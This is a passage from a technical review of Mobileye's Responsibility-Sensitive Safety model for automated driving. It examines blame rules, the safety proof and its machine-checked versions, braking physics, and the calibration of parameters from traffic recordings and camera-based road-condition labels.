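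Children behind parked cars are the hardest case. Mobileye calculates that a car's front camera would first see such a child when the car is less than 0.3 metres short of the child's path. It also calculates that a child running at 10 km/h needs 15 metres to stop, which is more than the width of most residential streets. The car would then have to be able to stop within 0.3 metres wherever it was on the road, so it could not drive even at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace. The correct stopping distance for the child is 5 metres, so the restriction would not apply to a car that stayed more than about 5 metres to the side. Few residential streets have that much room, so Mobileye's conclusion mostly holds despite the error.

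The 2017 paper and Mobileye's document differ on when a car is to blame for hitting a hidden pedestrian. In the paper, the driver may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run into the road. Mobileye's rule is stricter. The car is not responsible if it was not driving unreasonably fast, did not accelerate during the response time, then braked until the collision or a full stop, and had a lower average speed than the pedestrian between the exposure time and the collision. Otherwise, the car is at fault.

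Since both averages cover the same interval, the last condition means that the car avoids blame only if it travelled a shorter distance than the child. If the child emerges 1 metre to the side and runs at 10 km/h, the collision comes after about 0.4 seconds, before the car has begun to brake, so the car must have been travelling at less than 10 km/h. If the child has 5 metres to run, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² can avoid blame with an initial speed of up to about 17 km/h. Few drivers pass a row of parked cars that slowly. A car that followed the speed limit could therefore still be responsible under Mobileye's rule, but would not be under the paper's assumption.

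The first version of the 2017 paper had a third rule, under which the car was to blame for any collision with a pedestrian unless the car was stationary, the pedestrian was moving faster than a set limit, or the pedestrian ran into the car's side while the car was moving sideways no faster than μ.

### What the rules take as given

The definitions determine what a car should do once certain questions have been answered. Some of the answers come from traffic law and some from a map, but others have no particular source.

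| Judgement | How the paper deals with it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which route has priority | Signs, lights and the type of road | Who must brake at a crossing |
| Which route a car is following | Road geometry; if unclear, check every possibility | Whether two cars are in conflict at all |
| How fast a hidden vehicle may be going | Bounds for each place on the map | How far a driver must see before pulling out |
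| Whether a pedestrian may step out | The type of road and any traffic light | Whether a car must slow down near a pavement |
| How quickly a pedestrian starts and stops | 0.5 s and 2 m/s² in the examples | How much room a car must leave |
| How much wobble is normal | The tolerance μ | When a drift counts as a move |
| How far ahead an escape must be planned | The planning time T | When a driver must evade a crash |

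Right of way is the most important of these issues. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) points out that the term means different things in different countries and lacks uniform standards. The paper defines it as a preferential right to use a certain area of road for a certain time. RSS needs the holder of that right as an input before it can calculate anything.

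### Who is responsible

In the revised paper, a road user is responsible for a crash if it broke the constraints of the proper response. A crash can happen only in a dangerous situation, and if the two parties could see each other, one or both must have broken a constraint. The definition determines whether each party is responsible but does not divide the blame into shares, as a court might.

When a road user is hidden, it can be unclear who is responsible for a crash. In the paper's example, a driver follows another car at a safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the driver behind hits the stationary vehicle. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The swerving driver broke that rule but was not involved in the collision.

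Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object more generally that RSS considers cars in pairs and makes each responsible only for its own collisions. A driver who brakes repeatedly for no reason may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car hits that second car. In the logic they use, declining to refrain from bringing about an accident is the same as bringing it about, and they conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate crashes between others. But that equivalence does not cover the example, because in the same logic an agent brings something about only if its choice guarantees the result whatever others do, and the cars behind the first driver could still keep their distance. The example is a fair criticism of RSS even without the logic.

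The definition of responsibility also depends on the parameters, as a rear-end crash shows. A car follows another at a steady 25 m/s with a gap of 58.2 metres. The rear car's brakes manage exactly 4 m/s², the least that the rules require, and it has no room to swerve. The front car brakes at 9 m/s². The rear car accelerates at the permitted 2 m/s² for the half-second response time and then brakes as hard as it can. It needs 97.3 metres to stop and has only 92.9, so it hits the stationary front car at about 21 km/h. (Had it held its speed during that half second, it would have stopped 2.3 metres short.)

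| | a_max,brake = 8 m/s² | a_max,brake = 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap | 58.19 m | 66.0 m |
| The rear car's gap of 58.2 m | Just safe | Unsafe all along |
| The front car's braking at 9 m/s² | Too hard | Permitted |
| Responsible | Front car | Rear car |

The cars, the speeds and the damage are the same in both columns, and only a_max,brake differs. At 8 m/s², the rear car followed all the rules, but at 10 m/s² it should have dropped back before the front car braked. The rear car's weak brakes matter in the first column because of the duty to evade. If it could have braked at a little over 4.2 m/s², it would have had a permitted way to avoid the crash and would share the responsibility for not using it.

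Now suppose that the front driver braked at 9 m/s² because a child ran into the road. With a_max,brake at 8 m/s², the front driver is still responsible, because the constraint limits how hard a driver may brake, whatever the reason. The paper states that a driver should "never brake stronger than" a_max,brake, and the evasive manoeuvre has the same limit. At 50 km/h, with a child 11 metres ahead when the brakes take hold, braking at 9 m/s² stops the car about 30 centimetres short, while braking at the permitted 8 m/s² means hitting the child at about 15 km/h.

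Traffic law usually treats abrupt braking differently depending on the reason for it. The Vienna Convention forbids it unless safety requires it. *Comfortable Priority Handling with Predictive Velocity Optimization for Intersection Crossings* (2023), a paper on how automated cars should choose their speed at junctions, describes the law similarly: the rear driver is liable for failing to keep a safe distance, but the parties share the blame if the car in front braked unreasonably. Braking for a child is clearly reasonable, so under that rule the rear driver would be liable.

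Hasuo compares the limits in RSS to ruling out a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly, since nobody would hold the follower responsible for that crash. Clearing the follower also makes sense when the driver in front brakes at 9 m/s² to save a child, if that is harder braking than a careful driver should expect. But nobody is to blame for a comet, whereas the RSS definition moves the blame to the driver who saved the child. That driver may well be a human who doesn't know about a_max,brake, since Mobileye also presents RSS as a way to clarify liability between self-driving cars and human drivers.

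Mobileye doesn't mention this outcome in its analysis of rear-end crashes. It lets the front car brake up to the maximum and concludes that the rear car is to blame, which holds only if nobody brakes harder than the maximum. A regulator could make that true by setting a_max,brake above what any car can achieve, but cars would then have to keep longer gaps. An exception for braking with good cause would need somebody to judge the cause. The first version of the paper avoided both problems by blaming the rear car for any crash that did not begin with a cut-in, but that rule also blamed a follower when the driver in front braked hard for no reason.

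## What does the safety proof prove?

Under RSS, whoever failed to make the proper response is to blame for a crash. This rule works only if no crash can happen when everyone makes the proper response, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that none can. They show that a journey starts at a safe moment and that each safe moment leads to another without a collision.

### One lane, step by step

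Two cars travel along a single lane, and neither ever reverses. The moment when the gap becomes unsafe is called the danger threshold, and from then on the rear car makes its proper response. After the response time, it must brake until the gap is safe again. If it is stationary in a dangerous situation, it may not set off. The proof has four steps:

1. The journey begins when the rear car first sets off. The rule on setting off means that the gap is safe at that moment, and a car that has been standing still has not run into anybody.
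2. After a safe moment, either the gap stays safe for ever or there is another danger threshold. If it stays safe, the cars never collide, because a gap must become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing.
3. At a danger threshold, the gap equals the safe distance. By the definition of that distance, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped.
4. If the gap is safe again, the argument goes back to step 2. If the rear car has stopped, it may set off only when the gap is safe, and the argument goes back to step 2 from there.

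Suppose the rear car is doing 25 m/s, 100 metres behind a car doing a steady 20 m/s. With the baseline values used earlier, the safe distance is about 72 metres, so the rear car reaches the danger threshold after 5.6 seconds. In the worst case, it speeds up to 26 m/s during the half-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². After about 0.4 seconds of braking, it has slowed to about 24 m/s, and the gap of 67 metres is safe again. The situation was "dangerous" for less than a second, and the rear car kept enough room to stop if the front car braked hard.

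### Two guarantees

The induction guarantees that if the rear car responds properly, it will not hit the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than a_max,brake and does not reverse. The rear car needs no cooperation from anybody else. The guarantee doesn't cover crashes in which other cars hit the rear car from behind or from the side.

The other guarantee is that if all road users keep to the assumptions and respond properly, there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and count it as evidence that their definitions are sound. It also supports their way of assigning blame, because any crash means that somebody broke a rule or an assumption failed. The guarantee doesn't predict what will happen in mixed traffic. Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to end accidents, since other drivers, especially human ones, may not follow the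 rules.

Both guarantees hold for any parameter set in which a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake. Suppose a regulator lowered a_max,brake in the baseline from 8 to 4.1 m/s². Two cars at 25 m/s would then need a gap of only 21 metres, or 0.8 seconds. The proof would still be valid, but an ordinary emergency stop would exceed the maximum braking it assumes. The proof therefore cannot show whether the parameter values are sensible.

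### Several lanes and many cars

For a road with several parallel lanes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same induction to every pair of cars. If both cars make the proper response, either the distance becomes safe again or the cars stop approaching each other in at least one direction, lengthwise or sideways. For example, two cars that drift together and then straighten up may stay too close in both directions for miles. RSS still classes this as dangerous, but it forbids either car to move towards the other, so they cannot collide. The induction resumes if the distance becomes safe again.

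The paper gives no separate written proof for junctions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car always responds by braking, lengthwise or sideways, relative to its own route. They conclude that its responses to different cars cannot conflict, so the induction still works.

Conflicts matter because a car applies the rules to each nearby car separately. With twenty cars nearby, it makes twenty calculations. Each gives an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest. If it brakes at 4 m/s² for the car in front, it also satisfies any rule that only forbids it to speed up.

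A small change to the definitions would break this method. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a front car must also accelerate a little when another car approaches fast from behind. A driver with a braking car ahead and a fast one behind would then have to slow down and speed up at the same time. To resolve this, the car would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof.

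The actual rules also limit the front car, which must not brake harder than a_max,brake. A car in the middle of a queue may therefore have to brake at a_min,brake or more for the car ahead and at a_max,brake or less for the car behind. It can do both only if a_min,brake is no larger than a_max,brake. The lemma omits this condition, which is needed for checking cars in pairs as well as for the distance formula.

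Checking cars in pairs also ignores chain reactions, as in the earlier example of a driver who brakes repeatedly for no reason. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) adds the case of a car that suddenly changes across two lanes, causing a driver in the next lane to overreact and hit somebody else. This doesn't contradict the utopia result, since at least one of the drivers must have broken a rule, but the car that started it may have kept a safe distance from each of the others.

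### What has to be true

The proof depends on premises that aren't stated in the two guarantees. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff list several: the sensors are perfect, the car never mistakes one road user for another, no outside force disturbs the motion, everybody follows the same strategy, and vehicles stay in their lanes. The table combines their list with the premises in the 2017 paper.

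| Premise | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The car detects every relevant road user | It misses the car in front and never starts to respond |
| It measures positions and speeds correctly | It reads the front car's speed as 26 m/s instead of 25, so its baseline gap is 3.2 m too short |
| It starts braking within the response time | It takes 1 s instead of 0.5 s and needs 20 m more |
| Its brakes deliver at least a_min,brake | The road is icy |
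| The front car brakes no harder than a_max,brake and does not reverse | A driver brakes at 9 m/s² when the limit is 8 |
| The car knows where the lanes and routes run | Roadworks have moved the lanes |
| The hardware and software work | The computer restarts on the motorway |
| Everybody else responds properly (utopia only) | A driver drifts into the next lane and does not stop |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle bends by converting each position into a distance along the lane and a distance from its centre, which treats a curved road as a straight one. The conversion works if no lane is wider than half the radius of its bend, which is true of any practical road.

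The proof covers nominal safety, the paper's term for whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works. It excludes equipment failures by design. The car industry calls protection against hardware faults and software bugs functional safety, and already has a standard for it, ISO 26262.

### What the machine-checked proofs added

The 2017 proof was written for human readers. Two groups have since rebuilt parts of it in software that checks every logical step.

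Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X to prove that the safe distance is large enough and no larger than necessary, both for one car following another and for two cars approaching each other in one lane. Their model is a loop in which the cars choose accelerations, move for a short time and choose again. The main step was to find an invariant, a statement that stays true each time round the loop. For one car following another, the invariant is that if the front car braked at a_max,brake from this instant and the rear car at a_min,brake, the rear car would stop behind the front one. In the example above, the margin is smallest at the end of the response time, when the rear car needs a gap of 59.5 metres and has 69.5.

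Strauss and Mitsch then connected the model to working code. The model allows any acceleration within the limits, but a real controller has to choose one. They proved that a simple controller always chooses an acceleration the model allows, so the safety proof also covers the controller. They also proved that their translation into Python code preserves this guarantee, on the simplifying assumption that the computer's numbers are exact.

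Simulation can expose errors in the code or the model. A monitor derived automatically from the model compares each simulated step with what the model allows. In one test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that point, when a proper response could still have prevented the crash. If cars collide in simulation without an alarm, the model is wrong, and its designers can use the sequence of actions before the crash to find what to correct.

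Crisafulli and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle and found almost the same invariant. They modelled each car as a separate process and proved that RSS is safe for two cars in a lane. They needed about 700 lines to prove the invariant and another 100 to extend the result to any number of cars, which confirmed the 2017 paper's claim that the extension is easy.

They were more critical of the original proof. In their reconstruction, the proof relies on the inference that two cars have not collided during an interval if the front car is ahead at both the start and the end. This doesn't follow, because the rear car's path could cross the front car's and cross back in between. They also object that the proof doesn't properly handle the moment a car stops, when the equation for its motion changes, and that it confuses the response time with the interval between the car's observations.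 They found that the conclusion is still true under their assumptions.

The criticism about crossing paths applies only partly to the revised 2017 paper. Its proof of the distance formula tracks the cars' speeds throughout, but it works through only the case where both cars drive at their limits and assumes that milder behaviour is no worse. The Isabelle proof covers every permitted choice.

Crisafulli and colleagues also proved that a shorter distance is safe when a car is certain to hold its speed during the response time, because the formula can then use the car's actual acceleration instead of the maximum. With a one-second response and the acceleration and braking values in their comparison, two cars at 130 km/h need 89 metres between them instead of 114. With a response time of 0.03 seconds, which they consider typical of an automated system, the distance shrinks by only about a metre.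 The main benefit for such a car is a smoother ride, because it can adjust its speed gradually instead of alternating between acceleration and braking.

The sideways proof was the hardest, with 64 cases, because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping. Crisafulli and colleagues say the original paper gives no details of the sideways rules, but the revised version defines them and includes a short proof. Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways rules for later. Neither group has machine-checked the rule that combines the lengthwise and sideways responses.

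### What the logical accounts added

Hasuo gives such proofs a general structure, borrowed from the logic used to verify computer programs. In that logic, a condition that is true before a program runs guarantees something about the result. An RSS rule similarly pairs a condition the car can check now, such as a large enough gap, with a proper response that prevents a collision if the car starts it while the condition is true. The proof may assume that other cars follow the five maxims. The rule must ensure that its own car follows them too, but Hasuo can argue for this only informally, because the maxims are not mathematical statements.

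The proof shows that a car never crashes if, at every moment, it satisfies the condition of some rule or is carrying out a proper response that began when the condition was true. The theorem is hard to apply to a real car because the planning software is too complex to verify and the rules would have to cover an enormous number of traffic situations.

Hasuo's workaround leaves the complex planner in charge as long as at least one condition holds. When the car is about to violate the last condition that still holds, a simple switch hands control to a second program that makes the proper response. The proof then needs to cover only the switch and the second program. In situations that no rule covers, the planner stays in control and the guarantee doesn't apply.

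The safety proof does not guarantee that the car reaches its destination, and Hasuo acknowledges that RSS rules can sacrifice progress and comfort. A later goal-aware extension of RSS also requires a rule to guarantee that the car reaches its goal.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic of obligations that leaves out the physics. In this logic, even "do not hit the car in front" can mean two things. The first is that a car must ensure it doesn't hit the car in front. This duty disappears once a crash is unavoidable, and hardly any single action can guarantee that the car fulfills it over a long period. The second is that a car must not deliberately cause a crash, which it can satisfy with an action that still allows a crash to be avoided. The induction explains how RSS can meet the first, stronger demand, because following a rule at every moment can provide a guarantee that no single action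 can.

They also express the researchers' wish for agile driving as a permission. A driver who wants to change lanes doesn't have to wait for the other car to give way. The driver may still wait, so a car that waits forever breaks no rule.

### Errors of perception

The distance formula gives the right answer only if the car supplies the right positions and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on testing for perception. They argue that engineers can test new perception software, though not planning software, on recorded driving, because what a camera sees depends much less on the car's own decisions. Engineers can correct for the remaining effect by altering the recordings.

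The researchers also want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect each object. If each subsystem fails about once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. So about 100,000 hours of recordings could support a target of one fatal accident per billion hours. The calculation depends heavily on independence, which can break down when, for example, thick fog hampers a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. The planning result is a theorem, but the guarantee for the whole car is therefore only statistical.

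Hasuo points to several ways of making the rules themselves tolerate perception errors. Engineers can allow for some measurement error, use the confidence that a neural network reports in its detections, or look for disagreements between sensors. A larger gap can make up for measurement errors, but not for failing to detect the vehicle in front. If the front car's measured speed may be wrong by 1 m/s and its distance by 1 metre, a car in the baseline example can add about 4 metres to its gap.

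In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues use RSS to decide which missed objects matter. Standard scores for object detection count a missed car the same whether it is close ahead or far away. Volk and colleagues predict how everyone will move over slightly more than the time the car needs to brake to a stop. A missed object counts as safety-critical if it comes closer than the RSS distance in that time. They then estimate the speed of the possible crash and reduce the score accordingly, to zero if somebody would probably die.

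The method counts a missed vehicle even if that vehicle should stop at a red light, because its driver might not. This makes it stricter than RSS, which lets a car with priority assume that others will give way. Engineers can use the method to compare perception systems before a car goes on the road. But it can't tell a moving car that it has just missed something, because it relies on comparing the car's detections with a full record of what was really there.

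## What do physics and traffic data say about the numbers?

The safety proof does not establish which parameter values are sensible. Engineers can look for them in the physical limits of braking or in recordings of how people drive.

### How hard can a car brake?

Koopman and two colleagues worked through the physics in the same project in which they found the missing condition in the distance formula. Intel, which owned Mobileye, supported the research and employed one of the three, Jack Weast. The main finding is still awkward for RSS, because braking ability varies so much that a car that always allowed for the worst case would drive too cautiously for anyone to want it.

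A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road. On a level road, its maximum deceleration is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road surface multiplied by the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated driving system that adjusts to the weather, uses coefficients of 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow, which allow braking at about 7.8, 3.9 and 2 m/s². The baseline value of 4 m/s² for the rear car is therefore slightly too high for that wet road.

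On a road that falls one metre in ten, gravity reduces a car's maximum deceleration by about 1 m/s². This makes little difference on a dry road, but on snow it halves the deceleration and doubles the braking distance. If the coefficient of friction were 0.1, the car could not slow down at all on this slope.

Cars also can't brake as hard on a bend, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. At 25 m/s on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, turning takes 6.25 m/s² of the 7.8 available on a dry road. The braking and turning accelerations combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, which leaves about 4.7 m/s² for braking.

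Braking also depends on the vehicle's condition. Koopman and colleagues list overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres and worn tread among the reasons the rear car might brake less hard than its designers expect. The front car might brake harder than they expect because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres, or because the tyre pressure is low. Most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than 9.8 m/s², but the coefficient of friction can exceed 1 for some materials. No one can therefore rigorously prove a limit on the front car's braking without also restricting the tyres that people may fit.

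The safe distance depends mostly on the difference in braking between the two cars. In the table, both cars travel at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s². Each car can brake at 8 m/s² with good grip or at 2 m/s² on snow.

| Rear car | Front car | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good grip | Good grip | 15.9 m |
| Snow | Snow | 25.5 m |
| Snow | Good grip | 142.7 m |
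| Good grip | Snow | 0.8 m |

Snow under both cars adds less than 10 metres to the required gap, because the front car can't stop quickly either, but snow under only the rear car makes the gap nine times as long. Koopman and colleagues describe how two cars could have such different grip on a single stretch of road. The front car brakes on tracks cleared by other traffic, while the rear car is slightly to one side, on ice. In their own example, also with both cars at 25 m/s, a rear car on ice behind a front car on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre. Given their other values, this means the rear car brakes at less than about 0.7 m/s².

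The last row of the table comes from their extended equation, since the original formula gives zero. The difference between the two grows when the rear car is faster. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s whose overheated brakes manage only 2 m/s². The car needs about 75 metres to stop and the lorry needs 100, so any gap is safe under the original formula. In the extended equation, the gap closes by 5.5 metres during the response time and by 12 metres after it, so the car needs a gap of 17.5 metres. This case arises only when the car estimates how well each vehicle ahead can really brake, instead of assuming the same hard braking of them all. A designer would add such estimates to shorten the gaps.

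### Roads that change during the stop

All these distances assume that each car's braking ability stays the same until both have stopped. Suppose the rear car in the baseline example follows at the minimum gap of 58.2 metres when the front car brakes to a halt at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s². After three seconds of braking, it is travelling at 14 m/s and has 24.5 metres left, just enough to stop. If the road turns to ice at that point and the car can brake at only 1 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 44 km/h.

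The rear car kept the required gap and braked as hard as the road allowed. Under RSS, it would still be responsible, because it braked at less than a_min,brake.

Ice is only one way this can happen. Brakes can overheat during a hard stop or get splashed by a puddle. Koopman and colleagues also mention a cargo of slime eels spilling onto a road. The front car might also stop faster than any brakes allow, for example by hitting a boulder that has just fallen. Their most extreme case is a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The rear car starts down a dry slope, meets the ice halfway and slides. The front car, which has already slid through the bottom and up the other side, slides backwards into the rear car, even though the rear car had left a large gap.

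Koopman and colleagues choose not to account for these events by putting statistical distributions into the formula, because doing so could lose much of the benefit of having a proof. They also say that picking a "worst" case that is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem".

### Fitting the numbers to recorded traffic

Researchers can also choose the values from recordings of traffic, by searching for the parameter set whose safe distances best match the gaps drivers keep. Elli presented this approach for Intel in *AV Safety Metrics* (2021), and a journal version followed as *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021). The data were three hours of drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles at two places on freeways in Los Angeles. Elli classed a car-following event as safety-critical if a vehicle braked at 4 m/s² or harder, which happened in 0.15% of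 cases.

The researchers fitted the four parameters in two ways. The first brought the RSS distance as close as possible to the real gaps in safe events, without letting it fall below the gaps in critical events. The second brought it as close as possible to the gaps in critical events, without letting it exceed the gaps in safe events. The table shows the results, as listed in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), alongside two other parameter sets. The last column shows how far the rear car travels before it starts to brake.

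| Source of the values | Response time | Rear car's acceleration | Distance before braking, at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, safe events | 1.92 s | 3.8 m/s² | 55 m |
| Los Angeles, critical events | 0.12 s | 4.8 m/s² | 3 m |
| German highways, matched to a rule of thumb | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 16 m |
| Baseline from the worked example | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 13 m |

Neither fitted response time seems to measure how fast people react. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) uses a reaction time of 1 second for braking, a figure that goes back to research from 1960. The fitted times can differ from this because the recordings contain only speeds and gaps, and different parameter sets can produce the same gap. For two cars at 25 m/s, a response time of 1 s with rear braking of about 5.1 m/s² gives the same 58-metre gap as the baseline's 0.5 s and 4 m/s². Recordings at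 several speeds narrow the range of possible parameters, but drivers' gaps vary so much that the recordings may not identify a single set.

This matters when someone changes one fitted value and keeps the others. Elli replaced the response time of 1.92 s with 0.5 s, an assumed figure for an automated car. Making the same change to the two equivalent sets just described gives 40 metres for the set with harder braking and 58 metres for the baseline. The traffic data cannot show which distance is right for the automated car, since both sets matched the human gaps equally well.

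Ordinary recordings also contain very little emergency braking, so a_max,brake is hard to estimate from them. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* takes maximum braking values of 4.4 m/s² for cars and 3.2 m/s² for trucks from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* puts comfortable braking at about 1.67 m/s² and emergency braking on a dry road at about 9 m/s². If a designer lowered a_max,brake in the baseline to 4.4 m/s², the minimum gap at 25 m/s would shrink from 58 to 26 metres. If the front car then braked at 9 m/s², the rear car would hit it at about 61 km/h, when the front car had almost stopped.

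*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) also applied RSS to highD, but chose a_min,brake to roughly match a German driving custom. Under "halber Tacho", or half the speedometer, the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. With a_min,brake at 6 m/s² and the paper's other values, including braking of 8 m/s² for the front car, the RSS distance at 100 km/h is 48 metres, while the custom gives 50. With a_min,brake at 4 m/s², it would be 88 metres. The match makes the distance familiar to German drivers, but doesn't make it safe for a car that can't brake at 6 m/s². The paper also uses an acceleration of 5 m/s², well above the 1.2 to 2 m/s² that *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* reports for passenger cars in recent data.

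Drivers might also keep less distance than they should. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that recorded American drivers fell short of a recommended three-second gap by around 10% on average. At 25 m/s, their average gap would be about 67 metres, which satisfies the baseline RSS values. An average doesn't show how many drivers came much closer, and the French figures cited earlier suggest that many do. Fitting RSS to such drivers makes their habits the standard, including the bad ones. Elli's constraints partly guard against this by requiring the safe distance to be at least as long as the gaps in critical events, but a short gap behind a car that never braked hard still counts as safe.

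Other researchers have fitted RSS to particular situations. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, used recordings of everyday driving. Yang and colleagues cite a similar calibration by Liu and colleagues (2021) for cut-ins. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, calibrated the model for conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians and found it safer than both human drivers and automatic emergency braking. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, from Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM), which counts Mobileye as a member, sets out a plan to find representative values from existing American recordings.

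### Too strict in good weather, too lax in bad

Yang and colleagues conclude from studies by Xu, Liu and Chai that values matching average drivers may be too lax for bad conditions and may also waste road space in good ones. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) provide weaker support than the citation suggests, because they simulated cars and did not fit values to recorded driving. The formula still shows the problem. For a lane to carry 2,000 cars an hour at 25 m/s, each car can occupy 45 metres of road, which leaves a gap of 40 metres if the cars are 5 metres long. With the baseline's other values, that gap requires the rear car to be able to brake at about 5.1 m/s². This is easy on a dry road, but a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 limits braking to 3.9 m/s², which increases the required gap to 60 metres.

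The calculation assumes that the front car still brakes at 8 m/s². If the wet road also limits the front car to 3.9 m/s², the required gap falls to 19 metres, and the dry-weather gap of 40 metres is more than enough. Fixed values are therefore dangerous in bad weather mainly when the two cars have different grip. How likely this is depends on the tyres and on how patchy the surface is, which the rear car can't easily detect.

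Mobileye disputes that safety has to take up more road space. The full title of *Vision Zero* describes a way to eliminate accidents "without compromising traffic throughput". The paper allows any pattern of braking, so designers can replace the original worst case with a pattern closer to what their car will do. If the rear car in the baseline example is guaranteed not to accelerate during its response time, the minimum gap falls from 58 to 52 metres, and a lane can carry about 1,590 cars an hour instead of 1,420.

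Chai and colleagues write that RSS leads to "a considerable car-following distance", which makes traffic less efficient. They built RSS into adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a set gap, and simulated a front car that brakes suddenly. A version that accounted for the vehicle's intentions when calculating the distance was about as safe in most of the risky scenarios and followed the car in front more efficiently.

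Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, also considered the model too conservative. They used 6,146 car-following scenarios from recorded driving in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. Their modified formula used the car's acceleration at the previous moment instead of the maximum, and added a small gap for cars at a standstill. The modified versions drove faster on average and kept shorter gaps than the originals. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they were with human drivers. In most of the near-crashes, one modified controller raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

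These results are encouraging for RSS as a way to improve on human reactions, but they concern one car following another and don't show how a whole motorway would flow. The modified formula also no longer covers the full worst case. Like the shorter distance in the Isabelle proof, it relies on an assumption about the response time, in this case that the car won't accelerate harder, which an automated car can guarantee but a human driver can't.

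*Developing an improved automatic preventive braking system* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a compromise between RSS and emergency braking. The system limits how abruptly the braking force changes, which is one of the patterns that *Vision Zero* allows for. It was less conservative than RSS and braked at up to 6.7 m/s², while two emergency braking systems used 8.1 m/s² and still did not prevent all crashes.

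A conservative safe distance is a drawback when testing self-driving cars. *ScenePilot* uses each car's physical braking limit and sets the response time to zero. Under those conditions, two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes need no gap, while the baseline RSS values require a gap of 58 metres. At any distance between those two figures, a driver is in a "dangerous situation" under RSS but could still avoid a crash by reacting fast enough. *ScenePilot* aims to generate these cases as tests, and the RSS distance would exclude too many of them, although a rule that tells cars when to start braking needs the extra room.

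### Values that follow the conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose to keep the proof and change the numbers to suit the surroundings. Engineers already define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a car is meant to drive. The proposal divides the ODD into many small micro-ODDs, each with its own limits on quantities such as friction and slope. One might cover driving at 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and another might cover any hill with patches of ice. Engineers calculate the worst-case distance for each micro-ODD, and the car switches between them as conditions change.

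The car can't be certain which micro-ODD it is in, so it estimates this from the information it has. Near freezing, it might switch to a more cautious micro-ODD before it reaches a bridge, even if it has detected no ice. It might also switch if a ball rolls into the street, because a child may be running after it. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme can look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but reply that it separates what engineers can prove, the distance within each micro-ODD, from what they can only estimate, whether the car has chosen the right one. They leave the mathematics of choosing to future work.

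The scheme saves road space only when the car can rule out bad conditions. If ice might appear at any moment under the rear car alone, the micro-ODD has to combine poor grip behind with good grip in front, and the required distance becomes very long again. The car can then shorten it by slowing down. In the earlier example with only the rear car on snow, reducing both cars' speeds from 25 to 10 m/s cuts the gap from 143 to 29 metres.

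*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how nearby traffic will move, uses different RSS settings for highways and cities, with a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways. It estimates acceleration and braking limits from driving data because these vary with the weather, the vehicle and the driver's style. This makes its predictions more realistic, but the estimates have the same weakness as the calibration studies, because a driver who has braked gently for the last few minutes may still brake at 9 m/s² when a child runs into the road.

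Yang and colleagues let a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and answers in text, influence the safety limits while the car is driving. Every two seconds, the model uses the front camera's image to label the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather, the time of day and the street lighting. A fixed table turns the surface label into a coefficient of friction, which sets the car's a_min,brake. The other labels determine a visibility score, and the car lengthens the RSS gap as the score falls. A separate controller steers and brakes within these limits, recalculating 20 times a second.

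Before training for this task, the model got all four labels right in 42.5% of test images. After the researchers trained it on 8,448 labelled images from CARLA, a driving simulator, it got all four right in 98.3%. They then compared the full system with an otherwise identical one that always assumed a dry road and perfect visibility.

| Simulated test | Fixed values, successful runs | Values from the camera, successful runs |
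|---|---|---|
| Car in front brakes hard, dry day | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Car in front brakes hard, wet road on a rainy night | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Car in front brakes hard, snow | 9 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
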